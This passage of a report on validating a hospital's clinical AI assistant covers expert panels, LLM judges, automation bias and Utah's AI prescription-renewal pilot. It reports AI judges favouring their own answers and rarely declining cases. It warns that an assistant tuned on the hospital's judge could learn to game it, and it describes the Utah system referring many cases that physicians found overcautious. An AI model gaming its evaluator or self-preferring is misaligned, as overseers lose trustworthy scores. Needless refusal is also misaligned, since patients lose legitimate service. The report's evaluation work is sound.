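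Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, that better measurement can't resolve the conflict, and that an average represents nobody's view. They are right about the average, but this case seems easier to handle than they suggest. Any rater can check whether an answer includes an explicit reminder, and the hospital can set a policy before the rating starts on whether every answer needs one. The psychiatrists would still disagree about the policy, but this would no longer be hidden in the scores.

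The psychiatrists also disagreed slightly more about suicide than about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 of a point, respectively. Their harm scores are harder to use because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm.

### Ways to settle a conflict

Suppose five validators score the safety of a drug recommendation for a dialysis patient. Four nephrologists give it 5, 5, 4 and 4, but a pharmacist gives it 1 because the drug can cause serious bleeding when combined with the patient's blood thinner. The average is 3.8, the median is 4, and a majority would approve the recommendation, but all three results are wrong if the pharmacist is right.

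#### Votes and medians

A majority vote is quick and suits low-stakes questions, such as whether an answer is too long. It is a poor way to find errors that only one person is likely to notice. The table assumes that each validator independently catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs.

| Rule for rejecting an output | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
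| One validator decides | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two rejects it | 91% | 10% |
| At least two of three reject it | 78% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three rejects it | 97% | 14% |

A panel of three that decides by majority catches fewer errors than a panel of two in which either person can object, but it rejects very few correct outputs.

For scores on an ordered scale, using the median keeps one harsh or generous rater from moving the result. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters gave an average score of 2.47 while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21, and using the median limited that rater's influence. But the median also discounts a correct warning that only one rater gives, so it suits ratings of clarity and usefulness better than ratings of harm.

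#### Discussion and rank

Discussion works best when one validator has a fact that the others lack. The pharmacist can point to the interaction, the nephrologists can look it up, and that may settle the matter in a minute. In a follow-up review of the treatment advice by Zhang and colleagues, two clinicians coded the advice independently, discussed the items they disagreed on, and reached a consensus. The researchers kept the original codes, so an auditor could still see each clinician's judgment before the discussion.

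The most senior panelist may win a disagreement because of rank. If the head of nephrology says a drug combination is fine and that she uses it all the time, a junior pharmacist may withdraw a correct objection. The record then shows a consensus, which looks stronger than a split vote but may only reflect her seniority.

Some simple rules reduce this risk:

- Everyone submits a score and a written reason before the meeting.
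- The chair reads out the reasons without names, and the most junior member speaks first.
- A validator who changes a score writes down the fact or source that changed her mind.
- The final vote is private.

The hospital should also record how often each panel member changes position. If the department head's view prevailed in 19 of the last 20 disputes, she may be an excellent clinician, or the others may be deferring to her. Seeded errors can help distinguish the two, because the hospital already knows the right answer. If members correctly reject seeded errors but approve them after discussion, the discussion is making the panel worse.

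#### A senior adjudicator

When discussion fails, an adjudicator can decide. The adjudicator should meet the same requirements for specialty and current practice as the validators, and see their reasons but not their names. If nephrologists disagree with a pharmacist, another nephrologist is a poor choice to decide alone, so a clinical pharmacist from another hospital could join.

An adjudicator can settle a disagreement and still be wrong. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had five emergency physicians per case judge how urgently the patient needed care. An expert physician reviewed the results for 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's median in only six. Another reviewer might well have chosen differently again on cases this hard, so the hospital should record that the case was disputed as well as who decided it.

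#### A veto for severe harm

One credible objection that an output could cause severe harm should block it until somebody resolves the objection. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the safety of chatbots' responses to suicide risk. The most common type of disagreement, accounting for 27.5% of the 229, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Averaging those ratings would make a response look mediocre, which neither clinician believed. A majority vote could approve it without anyone examining the alleged harm.

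A veto needs limits, or one overcautious validator could block every recommendation. An objection is credible if the validator names the harm, explains how the advice could cause it in this patient, and gives a source or a clinical reason. If a validator gives a score of 1 without an explanation, they should be asked for one before the score counts as a veto.

Two qualified people who did not take part in the original rating should review the objection. They can lift the veto if they show that it rests on a mistake, such as a misread dose. They shouldn't lift it merely because most of the panel disagrees, and the software's developer should have no vote. If they can't settle the matter, the output counts as a failure. This will sometimes fail good advice, which is acceptable because passing bad advice could kill a patient.

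### When to record real medical uncertainty

Some disagreements should stay open because medicine has no settled answer. To allow for this, Linzmayer and colleagues let physicians choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately, or mark two neighbouring levels as equally defensible. Of the 667 cases the physicians labelled, 450 had enough agreement to receive a standard answer. The researchers classified the other 217 as ambiguous and kept the full spread of judgements.

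A split panel alone doesn't prove that the medicine is uncertain. Of those 217 cases, 133 came from Reddit posts, where patients often leave out facts that a doctor would ask about. Physicians can also agree when the medicine is uncertain. In the HealthBench grades, they disagreed no more often about questions without a settled answer than about clear ones, possibly because two physicians who don't know the best treatment can still agree that an answer should admit the doubt.

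The hospital should therefore first rule out other explanations for the disagreement. It can supply missing facts, clarify the criterion and correct factual mistakes, then ask for new independent ratings. If the validators still differ, each side should cite a recognized guideline or good evidence for its position. If both can, the hospital records the case as uncertain, along with each position and how many validators held it. If only one side can, its position is the answer and the other side's is a preference.

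For an uncertain case, the software should pass if it recommends any of the supported options and tells the clinician about the alternatives. It should fail if it presents one option as the only reasonable choice. A credible report of severe harm still goes through the veto process, because a dispute about treatment doesn't make every proposed dose safe.

The panel should decide whether a case is uncertain before it sees the software's answer. Otherwise, reviewers could excuse a wrong answer by saying that experts disagree. The hospital should also report results for settled and uncertain cases separately, with the number of each in every domain. If a third of the obstetric cases are judged uncertain, a high score on the rest is weak support for letting the assistant advise on pregnancy.

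## Decide what automated judges may do

If two validators each spend four minutes on each of the 495 cases that the hospital needs for its five domains, a careful review of each version of the assistant takes 66 hours of specialists' time. An automated judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs in place of a person, could do this review at a small fraction of the cost. The hospital has to decide which parts of the work it can safely hand over.

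### How an automated judge works

The hospital writes a prompt that contains the patient's case, the assistant's output, the rubric and instructions on how to reply. For a drug dose for a patient on dialysis, the rubric might include questions about whether the dose suits the patient's kidney function and whether it allows for the drug that dialysis removes. The judge replies with a score for each question and a short reason, and a program stores the scores. The reason helps a person check the score, but it may not reflect how the judge arrived at that score.

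Judges differ most in what they can compare an output with. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told each judge that it was an expert US physician and gave it a clinical question with eight unlabelled answers. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, then ranked all eight. This method requires no specialist time, but the judge can rely only on its own medical knowledge.

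In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) gave their judges an expert panel's diagnosis and reasoning for each case, so the judges only had to compare two answers, which is easier than solving the case.

A third option is a separate rubric for each case. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases. The researchers checked that a scoring model using each rubric gave higher marks to the outputs clinicians preferred. Rubrics written by a language model cost roughly a thousandth as much. The researchers recommend using them alongside the clinicians' rubrics, not instead of them.

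### How closely judges agree with physicians

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had eight language models score the same answers with the same rubrics. The table shows how often the three strongest commercial models agreed with the physicians, and how often the physicians agreed with each other. PrecepTron is the researchers' own judge.

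| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in difficult published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Management decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Diagnosis in emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

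No unmodified model matched the physicians on all five tasks. The models' strictness also varied by task. Claude gave an average of 71% of the marks on the published cases, compared with the physicians' 88%, but it was more generous than the physicians on the emergency patients. A hospital therefore can't correct a judge by adding the same number of points to every score.

Buckley and colleagues made PrecepTron by fine-tuning (further training) a smaller open model on physicians' scores. It needed only 2 to 46 cases per task to match or exceed the physicians' agreement on three tasks. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable. PrecepTron can run on a hospital's own hardware, so patients' records don't have to leave the hospital.

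These figures are less reassuring for treatment advice. Of the five tasks, management decisions are the closest to what the hospital's assistant does, and PrecepTron was 15 points short of the physicians on that task. The measure is also lenient on the two diagnosis tasks, where a score within one point of the physicians' on a 0-to-5 scale counts as agreement.

#### The judge copies its panel

PrecepTron learns to score as a particular group of physicians did, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits those physicians' preferences and biases. It would also inherit gaps in their expertise. If general physicians score the training examples for dialysis doses and repeatedly miss a dangerous interaction, the judge will learn to approve that interaction, and a comparison with the same physicians' scores will still show excellent agreement.

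The hospital can only find such a gap by testing the judge against people who know the domain better than the original panel. If it finds one, it can retrain the judge on specialists' scores. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored answers, which a few nephrologists could manage. Some of the answers have to be poor, or there will be too few low scores to train the judge to recognize bad advice.

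A judge also applies a weak rubric as faithfully as a good one. In one experiment, GPT-5 answered management questions after seeing only the start of each case. One case stopped partway through the words "alcoholic cirrhosis", after the patient's age and sex, yet PrecepTron still gave the answers at least 80% of the marks. The questions revealed some clinical details, but Buckley and colleagues also suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. A rubric is useless to the hospital if advice written without knowing the patient's kidney function earns high marks.

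### Judges against matched specialists

Feng and colleagues had three language models make the same comparisons as the specialists who rated answers to real clinical questions. They measured agreement on the order of the four systems with Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that two raters put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

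A tau of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs. The last column can be calculated from the published averages if no systems tied.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
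| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |

The judges usually agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best. A judge that put it first on all five qualities would get 15 pairs right even if it ranked all the other systems wrongly, and the combined jury got only 14. A hospital could perhaps use such a jury to spot a clear winner, but not to choose between the runners-up.

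Some of this disagreement may depend on which specialists took part. They rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so another group could easily reverse the order of those two. But the specialists clearly put GPT-5.5 last, and GPT-5.5 as a judge strongly favoured its own answers. The judges' scores also showed larger gaps between systems than the specialists' did, so a hospital that saw only the judges' scores would be too confident in the result.

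A larger group of physicians also disagreed with automated judges. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a multicentre study of real cases, published by Shi and colleagues in July 2026, in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. That alone doesn't show which side was right, but with so many physicians, a few unusual raters are less likely to explain the disagreement.

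#### The best evidence for judges

Rouillard and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. Pairs of specialists scored 330 diagnoses for patients in South African public hospitals. A jury of three language models scored the same diagnoses, and a second set of expert panels rescored 30 of them. The jury was stricter than the first panels but ranked the diagnoses in a similar order. The researchers corrected for this strictness with isotonic regression, which converts each judge score into the panel score it usually corresponds to, without changing the order. The corrected jury did at least as well as the second panels on every measure.

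The jury also seemed safer. Among diagnoses that the first panels considered dangerous, it rated 4.2% as much safer than they had, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. But the second panels' figure comes from at most two diagnoses, so their true rate could be far lower or higher, and the jury had the first panels' answers to work from. The study supports using judges to apply specialists' answers at scale, but it doesn't show that judges can work without those answers.

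Adding more models to a jury may not help much, because the models have some of the same gaps in knowledge. On eight diagnoses, at least one of the three models made a severe error, and on five of these, at least two made the same error. One error occurred because the jury lacked information that the panel had, namely that a stroke patient was young.

### Judges rarely decline a case

A good validator declines cases she isn't qualified to judge, but most automated judges hardly ever do. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a test built from 3,800 German medical flashcards. Five language models answered each question. Ten physicians and nine automated judges then marked answers correct or incorrect, and could decline if they lacked the expertise.

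The best automated judge agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a typical physician did, with a kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.709. But physicians declined to give a definite verdict more often on questions they found harder, while seven of the nine judges declined in at most 0.51% of evaluations. Two of the strongest judges gave a definite verdict on every answer.

Flashcards have short answers and test knowledge more than treatment decisions, so the agreement may not carry over to a hospital's cases. The judge's tendency not to decline is more worrying in a hospital, since an obstetric case with a missing blood pressure can look like any other case in a table of scores. Rather than rely on the judge to decline, the hospital should set rules that send a case to a person, for example when a key fact is missing or two judges from different developers disagree. It can also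 test the judge with cases that nobody could settle from the information given, and count how often the judge declines.

### Judges favour their own answers

Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference in eight models from four developers, using the 620 questions from Feng and colleagues' study. Every model answered every question and also judged all the answers. For each answer, the researchers calculated

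$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Because all eight judges ranked the same answer, writing a better answer does not by itself raise the result. The average bias was 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models showed it. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

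Blinding, which helps with human raters, did not eliminate self-preference. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places. One likely reason is that a model uses the same knowledge to write and to judge. If its training left it with the wrong dose for a drug, it will recommend that dose and then mark it as correct. Self-preference could therefore hide the errors the hospital is looking for. But Ansari and colleagues compared judges only with each other, so their study doesn't show how often a favoured answer was wrong.

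Other studies disagree on whether automated judges favour answers from their own model or model family. In MedQADE, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did, and five of six comparisons within a family showed the same bias. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference, and Rouillard and colleagues found none at all. Their judges may have had less room for preference because they used detailed rubrics and expert answers, whereas Ansari and colleagues' rubric contained only broad questions. Until somebody tests that explanation, the hospital should choose a judge from a different developer than the assistant's. To do so, it will need the supplier to disclose which model the assistant uses.

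### Test each criterion and each domain

Bokov and colleagues show why one overall figure for a judge's accuracy isn't enough. Six physicians scored AI-written second opinions from 0 to 3 on several criteria. The researchers then tuned a separate instruction for each criterion to bring the judge's scores closer to the physicians'. The table shows the judge's average error, in points, on cases not used for tuning.

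| Criterion | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Tuning improved the judge's scoring of management and facts but not of safety, where it was still off by about a third of the scale. On the final conclusion, the judge did worse than giving every report a 1.5, which could never be off by more than 1.5 points. Penalties in the error measure may explain part of this. Even so, a hospital could reasonably let this judge score management while people score safety.

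Automated judges can also lack local knowledge. Rouillard and colleagues describe a study in Rwanda by Williams and colleagues in which the best automated judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. The judges did worse on Kinyarwanda text and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

A judge's overall score can also hide poor performance in one domain, as the assistant's can. A judge that agrees with specialists on only half of the obstetric recommendations but 95% of the rest can still agree with them on 93% overall. And if 5% of recommendations are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect specialist 95% of the time.

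The hospital should therefore give the judge the same seeded-error test it gives human candidates, separately for each domain. A judge doesn't get tired, so its test can be longer. If the judge finds 54 of 60 seeded errors in one domain, its true detection rate there is probably between 80% and 95%.

### Divide the work

The evidence supports using an automated judge to decide what people should read first, but not to replace the specialist who defines a safe answer.

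| Part of the work | People | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers and rubrics | Write them and approve every change | May draft criteria for a specialist to edit |
| Testing the judge | Score the test cases and set the pass mark | Takes the test for each criterion and domain |
| Routine outputs in domains where the judge passed | Read what the judge rejects and a random sample of what it approves | Scores every output |
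| Outputs that could cause death or lasting injury | Judge every one | May add a warning but can't approve |
| Disputed or uncertain cases | Decide through the panel's adjudication process | Has no vote |
| Release of the software | Decide and sign | None |

Suppose the hospital reviews all 1,000 recommendations from one month, of which 4% are wrong. Specialists read all 150 in nephrology and obstetrics. The judge scores the other 850, catching 80% of the errors and wrongly rejecting 10% of the correct recommendations. People then read the 109 or so that it rejects and 60 of the 741 it approves.

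People then read 319 recommendations in total. If they recognize every error they read, they will find about 34 of the month's 40 errors, compared with about 13 if the 319 were chosen at random. This gain is the strongest practical reason to use a judge, although the catch rates are invented and the gain disappears if the judge performs badly.

A random sample of 60 approvals is too small to catch errors reliably. About seven errors remain among the 741 approvals, and the sample has only a 45% chance of including even one. To have a 95% chance, people would need to read about 260 approvals, which would bring the total to 519. The hospital might accept the smaller sample for minor errors, but the judge shouldn't approve anything that could kill a patient, because the sample could easily miss a fatal error.

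A judge also shouldn't count as the second specialist where the hospital requires two, because it may share the assistant's mistakes. As with any second validator, people should score their sample before they see the judge's verdicts. Any disagreement about possible severe harm goes to the panel, even if the judge gave the output full marks.

The developer shouldn't use the hospital's judge to tune the assistant. The assistant could learn to write what that judge rewards, and its scores would rise whether or not its advice improved. For the same reason, the hospital should withhold some test cases from both the developer and the judge.

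Buckley and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's version, its prompt and the data used to adjust it. They also recommend reporting its agreement with physicians next to the physicians' agreement with each other. The hospital can keep these details in the same kind of record it keeps for a human validator. It can retest the judge after the same kinds of change that prompt a human validator's retest, and also when the judge or the rubric changes. An outside company can update a commercial model at any time, so the hospital should use a fixed version where it can and test the judge every month on a short set of seeded errors.

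## Review each recommendation at the point of care

Panels and automated judges examine stored outputs, and no patient is waiting for their verdict. Suppose the hospital has now released the assistant. At three in the morning, it recommends an antibiotic and a dose to a general physician treating a dialysis patient with an infected catheter. She may have two minutes to check the recommendation, and she sees it before she has worked out her own answer. Unlike a panel validator, she can't decline the case, and she is responsible for what happens to the patient.

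Unlike the panel, though, she can question the patient, and may learn about a blood thinner that nobody recorded.

Review at the point of care is difficult mainly because clinicians gain most from advice outside their expertise, where they are least able to check it. In an invented example, a general physician working alone gets 50 of 100 dialysis doses right, and a nephrologist gets 90. The AI assistant also gets 90 right. Both doctors follow its correct advice, but the general physician catches only one of its ten errors, while the nephrologist catches seven. With the assistant, the general physician gets 91 doses right, a gain of 41, but misses nine errors. The nephrologist gets 97 right, a gain of 7, and misses three. This is why a hospital can't count on the clinicians who benefit most from the software to catch its mistakes.

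### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers record a clinician's judgment before she sees the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, she saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. She judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed her own. All the wrong advice came from CORA's own mistakes, since the researchers planted no errors.

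The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with help. The average does not show what happened when CORA was wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published figures.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
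| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When physicians had first answered correctly, wrong advice led them to give up that answer in 17 of 48 cases. In the other 44 cases of wrong advice, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none ended with a correct answer.

Inexperience is a poor explanation, because these physicians were answering questions in their own field. Only three were still residents, and 33 of the other 43 had at least four years' experience after residency. Chanda and colleagues also point out that the physicians didn't defer blindly, since when CORA contradicted a correct answer, they kept their answer about 65% of the time.

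CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who reviewed its answers. The physicians ended with a correct answer despite wrong advice 31 times, and with a wrong answer despite correct advice 67 times. The comparison favors the software, because exam questions contain all the relevant facts, while real patients' records are often missing some.

Bokov and colleagues summarize three randomized trials that show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In the two later trials, physicians with AI did not automatically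 do better than the AI alone.

#### Planted errors

A model's natural mistakes tend to fall on harder questions, which physicians are more likely to get wrong anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the AI misled them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the errors themselves. In an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians judged written cases with recommendations from a deliberately biased AI. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

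#### Low rates of harm can mislead

Pathologists in a randomized trial of lung samples seemed much harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and only 12 of them (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so the harm rate is the product of two quite different numbers:

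$$\underbrace{\frac{120}{5264}}_{\text{AI wrong: } 2.3\%} \times \underbrace{\frac{12}{120}}_{\text{harm when wrong: } 10\%} \approx 0.2\%$$

The first number describes the software, and the second describes the reviewers. If the same AI were wrong in 20% of readings at another hospital and the pathologists behaved the same way, the harm rate would be 2%. A hospital needs the second number to judge how well its clinicians resist bad advice.

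Ten per cent is still better than the 17 in 48 (about 35 per cent) among the dermatology physicians. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 120 include readings that a pathologist would have got wrong without AI. But the pathologists could look at the tissue itself, which probably made a wrong answer easier to reject.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from the same specialty. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the cutoff 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

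### Knowledge, time and attention

Expertise seems to protect a clinician mainly by giving her a correct answer of her own to compare with the machine's. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians recovered from wrong advice only if their initial answer had been right. Expertise gives less protection when the wrong answer looks well supported, or when the clinician is too rushed or inattentive to use what she knows.

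*Stuck on Suggestions* partly separates the effect of time from that of knowledge, because it tested the same kind of expert with and without time pressure. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments in both conditions, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. These results only partly support FDA's concern about urgent decisions. The study had too few cases for more than a descriptive comparison, so it could have missed a modest effect of time pressure on how often wrong advice overturned correct judgements.

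Attention is a separate problem from expertise. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed overreliance on automation to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip their own checks more often when they have a lot to think about. A nephrologist on her hundredth recommendation of the day may miss a wrong dose because she doesn't read it, even if she knows enough to catch the error.

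The distinction matters because each cause needs its own remedy. The examples in the table are invented.

| Why she misses the error | Example | What could help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lacks the knowledge | She doesn't know that dialysis removes the drug | A nephrologist or renal pharmacist | Telling her to be more careful |
| She lacks the time | Two other patients are deteriorating | A safe first step that postpones the full decision | A more senior reviewer with the same two minutes |
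| She isn't paying attention | The last 99 recommendations were fine | Fewer recommendations to approve, and a pause before the risky ones | A course on kidney disease |
| She lacks a fact | Nobody recorded the patient's new blood thinner | Asking the patient or the pharmacy | A second reviewer with the same record |

### Remedies and their evidence

#### Decide before seeing the advice

A hospital could have the physician enter her own drug and dose before the assistant shows its recommendation, so that she has an answer to compare with it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer first, yet they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. The study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so committing first may have helped without being enough.

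Asking doctors to think harder has a poor record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial of "cognitive forcing" strategies, which prompt doctors to stop and question their first idea. The strategies did not reduce bias in diagnosis.

The better reason to collect a physician's first answer is that the hospital can later use the record to count how often advice changed physicians' minds and check whether the changes were improvements. Entering an answer takes time, so it makes sense to require one only for recommendations that could cause serious harm.

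#### Show the sources

FDA's independent-review test depends on showing clinicians the basis of the advice, and sources can help them judge whether the advice is right. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its citations saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not.

The same citations made wrong answers more dangerous. When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support, but the gap is too large to ignore. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis despite containing errors.

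A genuine source may still not apply to the patient. For example, a guideline may give the right dose for an adult with healthy kidneys but the wrong one for a patient with impaired kidneys. The assistant should therefore display the relevant passage next to the patient's kidney function, age and other drugs, and the physician should check whether the passage applies to her patient. If no source supports the advice, she should treat that as a reason to stop.

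#### Call a specialist

When a physician lacks the knowledge to judge a recommendation, the natural remedy is to consult a specialist, although none of these experiments tested whether a referral catches more of the assistant's errors. The hospital should decide in advance which cases require a referral, such as any new drug for a dialysis patient, because a physician who doesn't know that a dose is dangerous has no reason to ask for help. The specialist should hear the facts of the case before the assistant's recommendation so that she, unlike the physician, doesn't start with its answer in mind.

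If the assistant refers too many easy cases to the nephrologist, she will start approving them without much thought. At night, she may only need to agree on a safe first dose by phone and review the rest of the treatment in the morning.

#### Limit who receives the advice

The hospital could show dialysis doses only to the renal unit. This would exclude the reviewers least able to check the advice, but they also gain the most from it. In the earlier example, the general physician would drop from 91 correct doses to 50 unless somebody else helped her.

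A compromise is to show her the recommendation but require a nephrologist or renal pharmacist to approve it before the pharmacy supplies the drug. She could act without that approval on routine advice in domains where a panel has found few errors. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements in a trial, so a hospital that adopts one should measure treatment delays as well as errors.

#### Track overrides

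An override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. An override log from the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would have mixed the 31 times they were right to resist CORA with dozens of times they were wrong to. A rising rate could mean that the software has got worse or that a new group of doctors distrusts it.

The rate is more informative when it is close to zero. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a clinician who has accepted 100 in a row has almost certainly accepted at least one mistake, because the chance that all 100 are correct is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The hospital's audits should therefore cover accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones.

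Edits have the same weakness. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Many researchers measured the amount of editing, but a doctor can rewrite a paragraph for tone and leave a wrong dose in the next one.

### Utah's prescription renewals

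Utah is testing how far a state can reduce this kind of review. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label. The system checks a prescription database and asks her about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. It then either recommends renewal or sends the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

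The size of the first batch is less clear than it should be. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) instead sets three phases for the whole system:

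1. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards.
3. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures for the first two phases.

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so reviewing 250 patients per class would mean 2,250 reviews, while reviewing 250 in total would average about 1.3 per drug. Five of the 192 drugs reduce clotting, and if patients were spread evenly across the drugs, only six or seven of the 250 would take one. Seven error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%, so a total of 250 could look reassuring but provide almost no evidence about the drugs most likely to cause a serious bleed.

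#### Who reviews the renewals

The agreement requires reviewers to have a Utah medical licence but names no specialty, although the drugs on the list range from antidepressants and contraceptives to glaucoma drops and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Most family doctors routinely renew many of these drugs, so a generalist can reasonably review much of the list. Flecainide is a good candidate for review by a cardiologist.

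The reviewers are also Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has begun an independent review.

#### The first results

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favors the system because the second physician reviewed only the first's objections, and might also have objected to some of the renewals the first approved.

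The system referred the patient to a physician in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is welcome in a new system. That view seems right at this stage.

*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the licensing board, also reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The design of the review supports that objection, because the physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, a physician could easily agree with it and be wrong for the same reason.

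The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates every disagreement between the AI and a clinician as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. It also says that outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system.

#### The dispute and the current position

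In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and complained that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

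That was still the case in October 2026, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has kept the program but dropped two drugs. The agreement was signed electronically on 24 October 2025 and runs for 12 months, so the pilot needs an extension to continue beyond that term.

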